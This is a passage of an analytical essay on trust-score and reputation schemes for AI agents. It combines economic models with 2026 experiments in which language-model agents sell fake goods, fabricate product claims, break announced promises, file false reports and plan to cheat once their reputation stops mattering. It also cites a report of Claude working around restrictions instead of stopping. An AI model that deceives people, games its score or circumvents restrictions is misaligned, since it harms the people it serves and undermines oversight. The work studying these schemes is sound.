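Dellarocas's sellers are most careful when their records are clean, because a first negative rating lowers the next bid. Contractors in the black-mark model are least careful with clean records, because clients under a two-mark rule treat a contractor with one mark exactly like a contractor with none. An agent at the top of a trust scheme will behave more like the seller if its benefits shrink after the first recorded violation, and more like the contractor if it keeps its tier after one.

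### False alarms

The main objection to heavy penalties is that they also hit honest agents. On the ladder, a false alarm makes an honest agent at 10 lose a total of 15 score-periods under the five-step penalty and 1 under the one-step penalty, where a score-period is one point of score missing for one period. If 2% of honest tasks set off an alarm, an agent that never cheats averages about 0.3 points below the ceiling under the five-step penalty and 0.02 below it under the one-step penalty.

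Because false alarms also weaken the deterrent, a scheme with 10% detection and 2% false alarms needs a penalty of at least eight steps, instead of seven, to deter a gain of 2. An honest agent then loses 36 score-periods to each false alarm. When detection is poor, a scheme needs penalties so large that honest agents lose a great deal from each mistake.

Dellarocas finds an unavoidable loss of the same kind. Buyers have to lower their bids after any negative rating, because they can't tell bad luck from cheating. This reduces the seller's maximum profit by $\alpha c/(\beta-\alpha)$ per sale, and showing more of the seller's history cannot recover the loss. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$, the loss is about 1% of the cost of effort, $c$. If 5% of buyers also give the wrong rating by mistake, it rises to 6.7%.

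Missing ratings do less harm if the site treats them as positive. This policy doesn't reduce sellers' maximum profit, but it requires wider margins. If only half of dissatisfied buyers leave a rating, the margin needed to sustain effort doubles. Recording only violations in an agent's trust score is much the same policy.

Sandi, the reporting system for messages to strangers, tolerates a few reports in each period to allow for false alarms. No moderator checks whether a complaint is fair, because Durak and colleagues want each recipient to judge by their own standards. They also want senders who have behaved badly to be able to recover if they improve.

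Suppose the maximum score is 10, the tolerance is three reports a week, and each further report lowers the score by one point. A sender at 10 that receives five reports in a week falls to 8. If it gains a point for each week with fewer than three reports, it needs two such weeks to return to 10.

The true tolerance is larger than the official one, because the server also discards a random number of reports so that senders can't work out who complained. In one configuration the official tolerance is a single report, but the server ignores about 18 on average. Senders can't safely rely on that average, because the server is guaranteed to ignore only two.

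The scoring rule gives senders a reason to postpone misconduct. A sender that goes over the tolerance this week gets a lower score, and recipients respond less well to it. If the sender puts off the extra misconduct until next week, it keeps the higher score in the meantime and ends up no worse off. The same reasoning applies each week until the sender's last period. The system relies on other safeguards to stop senders from opening new accounts.

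Leaving the first few offenses in each period unpunished is sensible when a typical offense is an annoying message, but not when an agent can make payments or delete files, because a single tolerated violation may then do serious damage.

### Penalties that grow with each offense

A scheme's penalties can also start light and grow heavier with each repeat offense. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, test this idea on language-model agents that compete in simulations of social media marketing, chatbot services and a shared fishery. Agents can report rivals for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version any report removes the rival from the simulation.

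Half of the agents were bad actors. The researchers created some by training a model on bad advice and insecure code, and others by instructing a model to win at all costs. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the specially trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, although their training did not involve reporting.

One remedy is a rule called Backfire. A small language model checks each report, and the rule removes an agent the first time the model rejects one of its reports. Backfire worked best in several of the settings where the bad actors had hints or instructions to abuse the reporting system. But it also removed good agents after honest mistakes or errors by the checking model. In the marketing simulation with aggressive bad actors, Backfire removed about as many bad agents as the escalating rule described below, but roughly twice as many good ones.

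The alternative is to give each reporter a reliability score and leave the reporter in place. An agent with $v$ valid reports and $f$ false ones scores

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+\phi(f)}$$

where $\phi(f)$ is the weight of its false reports. A new agent starts at 2/3. As long as its score is at least 2/3, its report is enough to trigger a check of the accused agent. Below that threshold, other agents have to report the same target before a check takes place.

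Ye and Steinhardt compare three ways of weighting false reports. The simplest gives them the same weight as valid ones, and another gives them triple weight. Under the escalating rule, the first false report has a weight of 3, the second 6, the third 9, and so on. Their formulas give the largest number of false reports that an agent can file without falling below the threshold:

| Weight of false reports | Out of 300 reports | Out of 3,000 reports |
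|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 1,000 |
| Triple | 42 | 428 |
| Escalating | 9 | 30 |

With equal or triple weights, an agent can keep lying at a steady rate, about one report in three or one in seven. The same weakness lets an agent on the ladder cheat at regular intervals. Escalation removes this weakness because the number of false reports an agent can get away with grows only with the square root of its total number of reports, so ten times as many reports allow only about three times as many lies.

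In the simulations, the escalating rule separated bad agents from good ones better than equal weighting in 10 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor, and it ranked first or second of the five rules in 11. These results show which agents each rule removed, but not whether any agent held back a false report because it feared for its score, so they are better evidence that escalation filters out bad agents than that it deters them.

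Escalation is also hard on honest agents over a long career, because every mistake counts against them permanently. By the same formula, a reporter who is wrong 5% of the time falls below the threshold after about 107 reports, and one who is wrong 1% of the time does so after about 3,200. The simulations ran for 15 rounds, probably too few for this to matter. The consequence is mild, though, since the agent loses influence over checks but stays in the system.

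The order of the reports matters too. Ye and Steinhardt show that a dishonest agent can reach the totals in the table by filing all of its valid reports before any false ones.

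## The case for limiting how much credit a score can hold

An agent that files all its valid reports first can use the credit it has saved up to file false ones later. CmdrTaco capped karma on Slashdot to prevent this kind of saving. Once benefits stop rising, extra points are useful to an agent mainly because they let it commit violations later without losing those benefits. Capping the score at that point may therefore deter more violations than leaving it uncapped, contrary to the usual worry that a cap weakens the incentive to behave well.

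### One ladder with a limit and one without

In the ladder with one-step penalties, perfect detection and a discount factor of 0.9, suppose benefits equal the score up to 10 and stay at 10 above that. If the score has no limit, an agent that has climbed to 50 can commit 40 violations in a row and still receive full benefits. With the score capped at 10, the first violation takes the agent down to 9, and it loses 0.9 in discounted benefits.

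| Limit on the score | Benefits | Agent's score | Loss from one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep rising | 50 | 18 |
| None | Stop rising at 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | Stop rising at 10 | 10 | 0.9 |

The first row has by far the strongest incentive, but no scheme can offer it for long, because an agent eventually has every permission there is to give. When the benefits stop increasing, the incentive falls from 18 to zero, even while the score is still unlimited. Adding a limit restores a little of it.

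A loss of 0.9 is still small, but the limit also makes larger penalties work. Suppose each violation gains the agent 2 and lowers its score by three steps. With the limit, an agent at 10 would lose 5.05 by cheating, which is more than it gains, so it stays honest. Without the limit, the agent can climb to 13, cheat, drop to 10 and climb back over the next three periods, and its benefits never fall. It averages 10.5 per period, against 10 for an honest agent. Raising the penalty to ten steps, or any other fixed number, would only make the agent build up a higher score before each violation.

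Under a capped score, an agent at 10 can only keep what it has by behaving well. An unlimited score lets it earn more, but the extra reward is the chance to cheat later without losing anything.

Banked credit also protects honest agents from false alarms. Suppose the top tier runs from 8 to 10, and 2% of honest tasks set off an alarm that lowers the score by one point. An agent that never cheats is then outside the tier less than once in 100,000 tasks. If the limit is lowered to 8, no agent has spare credit to use on violations, but an honest agent is outside the tier about once in 50 tasks. The sensible limit is probably a little above the threshold for full benefits, with only enough room to absorb the expected false alarms.

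### When buyers see the whole record

The ladder's rules fix what each score is worth, whereas buyers in a market decide for themselves how far to trust a seller. A long record can weaken the seller's incentives because buyers learn too much from it.

In the standard model of reputation, buyers don't know which of two types a seller is. A committed seller works hard on every job, whatever it could gain by slacking, while an opportunistic seller does whatever is most profitable. Buyers see only results, which depend partly on luck, so an opportunistic seller can profit by imitating a committed one. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2015) surveys the proofs that this possibility guarantees a seller a minimum payoff at the start. If results are noisy, the guarantee no longer holds in the long run.

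Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, show that a seller cannot forever keep a reputation for behavior it would have no reason to choose if buyers knew its type. Suppose hard work leads to a good result 90% of the time and slacking 10% of the time. An opportunistic seller that slacks on one job in ten gets good results 82% of the time. Buyers who know how each type behaves can eventually distinguish it from a committed seller, which always works hard. After 100 jobs, the opportunistic seller is about 19 times as likely as the committed one to have a record of 82% good results. After 300 jobs, it is about 7,000 times as likely.

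The seller could try to slack less, but then its reputation gives it less reason to behave well. If buyers expect an opportunistic seller to slack on only one job in a hundred, it gets bad results 10.8% of the time, against 10% for a committed seller, so buyers learn little from a bad result. Buyers who were 90% sure that the seller was committed would still be 89.3% sure after seeing one, so the seller has almost nothing to lose by slacking more. But if it slacks much more often, buyers can tell from its results that it isn't committed.

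Wolitzky's customers stop reacting to bad results because they are already sure that the firm is competent, whereas buyers here end up sure that the seller is opportunistic. In both cases, the growing record removes the uncertainty that made each new result matter. The theorem doesn't apply to good conduct that penalties can sustain even when buyers have no doubt about the seller's type. The lower bids that follow a negative rating in Dellarocas's auctions are one such penalty.

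### A rating with a few values

If buyers learn too much from a full history, a scheme can show them less of it. In Ekmekci's model, a central body sees every result and uses a fixed rule to announce one of a finite number of ratings each period. Buyers see the rating but no past results. The capped ladder is a simple system of this kind, with eleven possible ratings.

The ratings keep buyers from ever becoming certain. Suppose 10% of sellers are committed, and a committed seller holds the best rating 90% of the time, while an opportunistic one holds it 60% of the time. A buyer who sees the best rating raises their estimate of the chance that the seller is committed from 10% to about 14%. A buyer who sees the same rating a thousand sales later makes the same estimate. The results of those thousand sales would have shown whether the seller is committed, but buyers can no longer see them.

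Ekmekci compares the seller's profit with its Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would earn if it could publicly commit to its best policy and buyers responded to that commitment. When buyers see the seller's full history, the seller may come close to this payoff at first but cannot count on it later. If they see only a rating from a suitable set, there is an equilibrium in which the seller's expected future payoff is close to the Stackelberg payoff after every history, including a long run of bad luck. The result holds only if there is initially some chance that the seller is committed. If buyers know that it isn't, hiding past results can't raise the payoffs anyone can reach.

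The seller has little incentive to behave well once it has the best rating. By Vong's account, it works hard at the ratings in between and eases off at the top. Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, says that in the same equilibrium the seller makes an effort in almost all periods. Both descriptions can be right only if the seller spends little time at the best rating. The bad results from easing off would then soon lower its rating. That is a good outcome for a shop that disappoints one customer at worst, but it is less reassuring if agents with the best rating can make payments without anyone checking.

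Ekmekci also does not prove that buyers and sellers will reach this equilibrium. The same ratings may allow other equilibria with less effort and less trust, and the theorem does not rule them out. Who gains also depends on the rating system. Ekmekci constructs other finite systems that leave almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off.

The central body must also follow its rule honestly. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models a platform that assigns good and bad reputations to sellers and earns a commission on each sale. The platform has an incentive to inflate its ratings, because buyers who trust more sellers buy more. Buyers cannot check an inflated rating against the results if the scheme hides them.

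### Short records and the wait for a clean one

Dropping everything older than a certain age also limits what a record holds. This also keeps buyers uncertain, but the seller knows when bad behavior will drop off the record and can wait for that date. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a market where each new buyer sees only what the seller did in the last few periods.

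In a simplified version, each buyer sees the seller's record for the last three periods. After the seller cheats a buyer, the next three buyers see the lapse and know that the seller is opportunistic. They trust it anyway, a little more each time, because they expect it to wait until the lapse has left the record and someone trusts it fully. The fourth buyer sees three honest deals and can't rule out that the seller is committed to honesty. This buyer trusts the seller most and gets cheated, and the cycle begins again. Liu and Skrzypacz call the growing trust a "reputation bubble", which well-informed buyers help to inflate, to the detriment of the uninformed buyers who come after them.

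In such a market, a spotless recent record is the most dangerous one to rely on. Sellers don't behave this way in every model with imperfect records. The phone sellers in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, for example, do best by lying at a steady rate. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), which studies sellers that can erase parts of their records, raises a different doubt about the bubble. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, trust depends on the time since the last bad review, not on the number of good ones, but studies of eBay find that sellers with more good reviews make more sales.

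Pei instead lets buyers see how many times the seller took each action in the last $K$ periods, but not in what order. This is close to what some marketplaces display. eBay, for example, prominently shows the number of positive and negative reviews from recent months, but not their order.

In Pei's example, a buyer orders customized goods. The seller either customizes them or sends standard ones, and the buyer either keeps the whole order or returns part of it. The payoffs below are one set of values that fits the model, with the seller's payoff first.

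| | Buyer keeps the order | Buyer returns part |
|---|---|---|
| Seller customizes | 0.7, 1 | −0.3, 0.8 |
| Seller sends standard goods | 1, −0.8 | 0.2, 0 |

Customizing lowers the seller's payoff by 0.3 if the buyer keeps the order and by 0.5 if the buyer returns part of it, because customized goods are hard to sell to anyone else. Pei proves that, because of this difference, a seller with a good reputation never exploits it planning to rebuild it later. To rebuild, the seller would have to customize for buyers who don't trust it, losing 0.5 each time. If future trust is worth that loss, then keeping the trust it already had was worth losing 0.3.

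A patient seller can therefore secure a payoff of about 0.7 per period by always customizing. This holds in every equilibrium, even if buyers see only the seller's latest action.

The missing order matters because a buyer who sees only totals can't tell a fresh lapse from one that is about to leave the record. Trust therefore can't rise gradually as the lapse gets older, as it does in Liu and Skrzypacz's model. The order of events may not explain the whole contrast, though, because the payoffs also differ. Liu and Skrzypacz assume that a seller never gives up less by being honest when buyers trust it. An AI agent's payoffs could resemble those in either model. If more freedom brings larger temptations, the agent gives up more by staying honest as trust grows, and Pei's argument against cycles no longer applies.

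A long record can still do harm under Pei's assumptions. With these payoffs, a buyer keeps the order as long as the chance of getting standard goods is no more than 20%. Suppose the record covers ten orders and the seller sends standard goods once in every ten. Each buyer sees one lapse, puts the chance of another at about 10%, and keeps the order, so the seller averages 0.73 instead of 0.70. If the record covers only three orders and the seller cheats once in every three, the chance is 33%, so buyers return the goods and the seller can't sustain the pattern.

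A longer record thus lets more buyers see a lapse but gives each of them less reason to act on it. Pei shows that when $K$ is below a cutoff, the seller customizes in almost all periods in every equilibrium and buyers do about as well as they could. Above the cutoff, some equilibria are worse for buyers. A trust scheme that automatically lowers permissions avoids this particular problem, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether anyone still wants to impose it.

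Short records can also fail because buyers watch one another. In *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020), each buyer sees a small part of the seller's record and learns mostly from what earlier buyers chose. Buyers may then learn so slowly that even a patient seller gains nothing by building a reputation. Cripps and colleagues give a reason to avoid the obvious remedy, which is to show every buyer the complete record.

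### How fast a score should forget

A scheme can give results less weight as they age, instead of counting them all in full or dropping them at a fixed age. Hörner and Lambert work out which weights would get the most effort from the worker in Holmstrom's career model, where employers pay in advance based on how talented they think the worker is.

They introduce the problem with a worker whose career lasts two or three rounds. In the three-round case, the worker makes no effort in the last round, since no later wage depends on it. Employers see the first result before the second round, but before the third they see only a rating that combines the first two results. Suppose the worker's discount factor is 0.5 and the variance of talent is ten times that of luck. The second result has a weight of 1 in the rating, and the rater chooses the weight of the first.

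| Weight on the first result | Effort in round 1 | Effort in round 2 | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| −0.4 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Equal weights give employers the best estimate of talent, but workers put in the least effort under them. Workers try harder when the rating ignores the first result, and harder still when it counts that result against them. Subtracting part of the first result removes some of the effect of talent from the rating but keeps the effect of the latest effort. Employers adjust by inferring more talent from each point of the rating, so one more unit of effort in round 2 raises the next wage by 1.26, compared with 0.48 under equal weights.

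The best weight is negative only because talent varies so much here and the worker is impatient. If talent and luck varied equally, the best weight on the first result would be about 0.4, which is ordinary decay.

Hörner and Lambert find that for long careers, where talent drifts over time, the best rating is the sum of two running totals. One is the rater's estimate of the worker's talent. The other, which they call the incentive state, discounts past results at the worker's discount rate. A patient worker will work hard today to improve ratings far in the future, so old results can keep nearly all their weight in this second total. An impatient worker needs a rating that reacts at once, although employers learn less about talent from such a rating.

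Common scoring rules only roughly match the best rating. An exponential moving average has a single decay rate, but the best rating usually needs two, so the last published score and the latest outcome aren't enough to calculate the next score. A rolling window of 100 tasks gives each task full weight until 100 tasks have passed, then none. Much of that weight comes too late to motivate an impatient agent, while a patient agent would also be motivated by weight beyond the window. Hörner and Lambert also find that random noise in a rating always reduces effort. By that standard, a scheme like Sandi, which discards a random number of reports to protect the privacy of people who complain, weakens incentives.

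The most effective weights also depend on employers forgetting old ratings. In the example, an employer who remembered the rating from round 2 could work out both results and would ignore the rater's weights. If past ratings stay public and the rater has only one source of information, it does best to publish everything. With several sources, the rater can still withhold some information, but the weight on older results should decay at a different rate. In a 2015 draft, Hörner and Lambert set this decay rate for public ratings at the square root of the discount rate, with both measured relative to the rate at which talent drifts. At a discount rate of 0.04, the decay rate would be 0.04 if old ratings are hidden and 0.2 if they are public.

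Decay can strengthen incentives at a ceiling more directly. Suppose every score falls by one step each period, good conduct adds two, and a violation takes away one. Below the ceiling, an honest agent still climbs one step per period, and an honest agent at 10 stays there. A violation at 10 now leads to 8 instead of 9, because the agent also loses a step to decay that good conduct would have offset. The agent's discounted loss rises from 0.90 to 2.61, which is enough to deter a violation that gains it 2. The drawback is that an honest agent with no work to do also loses a step each period.

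A scheme can forget good and bad conduct at different speeds. Banked credit builds up when old good conduct counts for too long, and Liu and Skrzypacz's cycle restarts when a lapse is no longer visible. Letting credit fade quickly and violations fade slowly would counter both problems, though it would also prolong the effect of every false alarm.

### Closing the record at the top

Vellodi (2026), in *Ratings design and Barriers to Entry*, recommends going further and recording nothing more about those who have reached the top. He bases this on a model of whether reviews keep new firms out of a market. Firms are of high or low quality, and at first nobody, including the firm itself, knows which. A firm's rating is the probability, given its reviews, that its quality is high. Firms pay to enter, prices are fixed, and each firm can serve only so many customers.

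Consumers who follow ratings visit only firms above a certain threshold. A firm below the threshold sells nothing to them, so it has a lot to gain from new reviews and little to lose. A firm above it already sells all it can, so a better rating brings it nothing and a worse one could ruin it. New firms therefore want reviews to come quickly, while established firms want them to stop. If the site publishes every review, new firms get reviews slowly and established firms get them quickly, because busier firms collect more reviews.

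Vellodi finds that "tenure" is the best policy for consumers among rules that ignore some fraction of reviews depending on a firm's rating. Once a firm's rating reaches a certain level, the site stops adding reviews, and the firm keeps its rating and as many customers as it can serve for as long as it stays in business. If tenure comes at a rating of 0.8, one tenured firm in five is of low quality, and consumers won't learn which from later reviews. But more firms enter because they can expect secure profits, so fewer consumers find that every good firm is full. In the model, this benefit outweighs the loss in quality.

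The case for tenure depends on fixed prices. If firms can charge more as their ratings improve, even the best-rated firms gain from further reviews, and publishing every review is again the best policy.

Vellodi's result also depends on each firm's quality staying the same. The firms can't choose to do worse work after tenure, so they aren't tempted to when their records close. But if an agent can choose to behave worse, its score can't deter any temptation once the scheme stops recording what it does, because no violation will be recorded.

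## The case that trust scores select AI systems but do not motivate them

The firms in Vellodi's market cannot choose their quality, so ratings help customers find good firms without making any firm try harder. Some people think AI systems are like these firms. On this view, a trust score helps an operator decide which agent to rely on. It gives the agent no reason to behave well, because a deployed language model may not know its score, remember earlier tasks or care what access it gets next month.

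The difference in continuation value between a high score and a lower one does not affect what such an agent does. The incentive is zero at a score of 5 or 10, so a cap cannot reduce it. If the agent behaves well, it does so because of its training and instructions. Accumulated credit does no harm either, since the agent is not building it up to offset later violations.

A ceiling still makes scores less useful for sorting agents, especially if operators see only tiers. Suppose each violation lowers an agent's score by one step and the top tier runs from 8 to 10. An agent that commits violations at random in 10% of its tasks will be in the top tier about 99.9% of the time. An agent that commits violations in only 1% of its tasks will almost never leave the tier either, so the two look the same. An operator who thinks scores select agents but do not motivate them should therefore want the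 complete record with no cap. Ekmekci's model leads to the opposite advice, because hiding past results in that model preserves the seller's incentives.

### How a score could still affect conduct

A platform can put the score in the agent's prompt, along with the rules for how it changes. If the prompt also gives the agent a long-term goal, such as maximizing sales, the agent can work out how a violation would hurt that goal. It doesn't need to remember anything, because the prompt supplies the information each time.

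An agent that keeps notes across tasks can learn the same thing from experience. It may discover that it lost permissions after a violation, even if nobody shows it the score.

A developer could also use the score as part of the reward in training. The model then needs neither the score nor a memory in deployment, because training has already shaped its habits. But a ceiling on the score can lead training to reward violations at the top. Suppose the reward for each training task is the change in the ladder score, plus 1.5 if the model commits a violation. With one-step penalties, honesty leaves the score two steps higher than a violation would at a score of 5, but only one step higher at 10, where the score can't rise. The 1.5 bonus is too small to offset the two-step difference but more than offsets the one-step difference, so training favors honesty at 5 and cheating at 10.

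A model that can't see its score has to learn to behave the same way whether the score is 5 or 10. If 30% of its training tasks start at 10 and the rest at 5, honesty is worth 1.7 steps on average, more than the 1.5 from cheating. If 90% start at 10, honesty is worth only 1.1 steps, and the model learns to cheat at every score.

Finally, the agent's developer or owner may respond to the score. They remember the record and profit from the agent's access, so the economics of reputation applies to them even if it doesn't apply to the model. They can retrain the model, add checks or replace it. But a ceiling can weaken their incentive too. For the agent that commits violations in 10% of its tasks, halving that rate raises its time in the top tier only from 99.86% to 99.99%, a gain that would hardly cover the owner's costs.

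Six experiments from 2026 offer evidence about prompts and memory. None trains a model on its trust score or lets a developer respond to that score. In most, the prompt also tells the agents to maximize their own payoff. The experiments can therefore show whether a model acts on an incentive it is given, but not whether deployed agents have such incentives.

### Gossip and visible records

The best evidence that reputation can motivate language models comes from a game about helping strangers. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents take turns as donor and recipient. A donor can accept a small loss to give the recipient a larger benefit. No pair meets twice, so only other agents that have heard about a donor's generosity can reward it. In one version of the game, each recipient sends everyone a message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise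 to criticism.

The table gives the share of decisions in which donors helped when the game had no fixed end. The last four rows cover the models that Zhu and colleagues classify as reasoning models.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
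| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |

In another version, the agents knew which round would be the last. An agent has no selfish reason to help in the last round, so it has no reason to earn goodwill in the round before, and so on back to the first. The reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip, while some chat models kept helping. Cooperation also generally fell when Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor, especially among the reasoning models. These models adjusted their behavior to how much a good reputation would help them later, which a system with fixed conduct would not do.

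The gossip game has no score, so it has no ceiling. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared the convention that 1 was good. Even with that convention, several models cooperated less than they did with full messages. A bare number in a prompt may affect an agent less than a sentence about what it did.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect of reputation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish play benefits each individual but leaves the group worse off. In the reputation condition, agents changed partners every round and saw what each new partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed the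 records of the partner's earlier partners. After each round there was an 80% chance of another.

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with other ways to support cooperation. On their scale, 0% means everyone plays selfishly and 100% means everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average share of the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|
| One round, no support | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% |
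| Reputation, simple record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma with the simple record, the share of the gains fell from 54% at a 70% chance of another round to 41% at 80% and 32% at 90%, even though a higher chance should lead to more cooperation. With the fuller record, there was no clear trend.

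These results fit the selection-only view better than the incentive view, but a good record was also worth less in these games than it is in theory. When a partner had just played selfishly, agents punished it by playing selfishly 80–100% of the time. However, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. A model that anticipated this had less reason to build a good record.

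Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earn more, which is one way owners might respond to results. In this simulation, repeated play, mediators and contracts achieved at least 99% of the possible gains. They could not apply the method to reputation, where partners change every round.

### The last round in a market

An agent's behavior in its last round can show how much its earlier honesty depended on expecting more rounds. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. The sellers knew that trading would last ten rounds. Each saw its own totals of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had no upper limit. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller made $4 by selling a good product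 honestly, but $6 by passing off a poor one as good.

In every round, the researchers asked each seller to imagine that this was the final round and that its reputation was about to be deleted. The sellers did not remember these interviews. Every seller in all five runs said each time that it would switch to poor products. During actual trading, the sellers' written reasoning about fake products turned to deception much more often in rounds 8 to 10.

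GPT-4o can evidently work out what a last round means for a profit-maximizing seller. It is less clear that ratings kept the sellers honest before then, because ratings had no effect on sales in this market. Prices were fixed and the buyers together had more than twice the money they needed to buy everything on sale, so every product sold at the same price whatever the seller's rating.

A seller that worked this out would have cheated from the first round, making $54 a round from nine fakes instead of $16 from four good products. Yet only 13% of sales under ratings alone were fakes when Lei and colleagues compared that scheme with another. The sellers may have been honest out of habit, as the selection-only view suggests, or they may have been protecting ratings they thought mattered, since their prompt said a higher rating "may attract more buyers".

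The other scheme let sellers back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a poor product could challenge the claim and take the deposit, leaving the seller with a $2 loss on the sale. Fakes fell to 3% of sales. The penalty comes in the same round as the violation, so it can deter an agent with no memory and no future in the market.

Another result is hard to explain as a calculated response to incentives. In further runs, the researchers let sellers exchange messages and opened the discussion with news of rising fees, a price war or an urgent loan payment. Under ratings alone, the number of fakes sold fell from about 46 per run to between 7 and 10, even though financial pressure should make cheating more tempting.

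### Merchants that see a capped rating

The marketplace simulation by Yang and colleagues comes closest to testing agents at a ceiling. Its merchants, which run on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, write product listings and can invent attractive attributes, such as "fully waterproof". Each merchant sees its rating, which is capped at five stars, falls after complaints and recovers over time. The prompt tells merchants to maximize long-run sales and that sales depend on the rating, but it doesn't tell them that false claims lower the rating.

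Some merchants kept a high rating whatever they claimed, as if they had unlimited banked credit. For others, false claims led to complaints and a lower rating. Both groups received the same kind of neutral reminder to review their work, at matching times. Merchants who could see their ratings fall invented about as many attributes as those whose ratings could not fall. This result is the strongest support in these experiments for the view that trust scores select AI systems but do not motivate them.

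Merchants became much more honest when a different note followed the drop, saying that their rating and sales had fallen because of a change they had made and that they should reverse it. With a version of the note that stayed in the prompt after the rating recovered, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

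Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because merchants that could lie without losing reputation never saw the note and kept lying. But the note also told merchants what to do. The researchers report that when a version of it appeared in every round, even merchants whose ratings could not fall became honest, so the wording may have mattered more than the penalty.

Without the lasting version of the note, merchants told the truth while their ratings were falling and started lying again once the ratings recovered. Critics of ceilings would expect this pattern of more violations near the top. However, the note disappeared as soon as the rating stopped falling, so the merchants may have stopped following the instruction because they could no longer see it. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of a high rating.

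Explaining the penalty in the prompt had mixed results. In a related test with strong pressure to beat competitors, Yang and colleagues warned merchants that false claims would damage their reputation. With this warning, 48% of the claims added by GPT-4.1 mini and 43% of those added by Gemini were false, well below the usual level. The share was still 81% for Gemma and 72% for Llama. In the main marketplace, merchants that read an explanation of the penalty every round still fabricated about half of the claims they added.

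Merchants were also bad at exploiting leniency. Yang and colleagues told some of them, without saying what the rate was, that the platform forgave a small rate of complaints and that staying just below it was the most profitable strategy. A merchant that judged the rate perfectly would have misled about 2% of buyers. The models overshot, and false claims made up 47–77% of what they added. Under the penalty rule Yang and colleagues propose, their ratings fell sharply, and they misled 24–35% of buyers.

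An agent on the ladder would have an easier problem, because it could read the exact penalty in the rules. But many real schemes don't publish their tolerances, and an agent that can't estimate them can't plan around them.

### What a high score records

If trust scores only select AI systems, their value depends on whether past conduct predicts future conduct. The setup in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* ensures that it does. Five parties negotiate a series of deals that each need four votes, and one party has secret instructions to prevent any agreement. Each party privately scores its trust in the others from 0 to 1. The saboteur cannot see how the others score it, and its instructions never change, so the scores cannot improve its behavior.

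The agents, which ran on models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, identified the saboteur within a few games. When their prompts explained how to use the scores, they reached agreement up to 23 percentage points more often than agents that kept no scores. Without that guidance, accurate scores did not significantly improve the results.

Conduct is harder to predict when agents have no fixed instruction to sabotage or cooperate. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. In groups where all the agents ran on the same model, GPT-5.2 went against its announcements 97% of the time in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but only 15% of the time in a game that rewards the group according to the lowest effort among its members.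 Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 62% across the games, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10% to 99%. A clean record in one game would have been poor evidence of how the same model would behave in another.

A high score can also reflect something other than the conduct an operator cares about. After each round, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. They saw the ratings they gave but not the ones they received. In the restaurant game, everyone does better if all five order cheap meals, but each diner gains by ordering an expensive one because all five split the bill.

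In groups of one Claude agent and four GPT agents, or one GPT agent and four Claude agents, nearly all the agents at first promised to order cheap meals and then ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing their expensive orders. Trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to about 4, yet each agent still earned 2 points a round, although all of them could have earned 3. The ratings correctly reflected that the agents now kept their word, but the agents were no more cooperative than before.

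Shi and colleagues describe several games in which broken promises became rarer over the ten rounds, and they report no surge in broken promises at the end. But unless the agents knew which round was the last, they had no reason to behave differently in it. The agents also never saw their own ratings, so these results can't show how an agent behaves when it knows its score is high.

### The missing test

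None of these six experiments varies only how far an agent's score is from the maximum, so they don't show whether a language model that behaves well at a middling score would behave worse at the maximum.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would give a model the rules of the ladder and a chance to gain 2 by cheating, with its score at 5 in half the runs and at 10 in the rest. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that weighs its future should cheat only when its score is 10 if the penalty is one step, and at neither score if the penalty is three steps. An agent that ignores its score should cheat equally often in every condition, and hiding the score should make no difference.

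Some misconduct may not involve weighing future access against an immediate gain. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that is simply persisting with its task isn't making that trade-off, so lowering its score from 10 to 5 would probably not stop it. The operator could still use a record of such incidents to decide what the agent may do unsupervised.

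### Agents with memory, budgets and accounts

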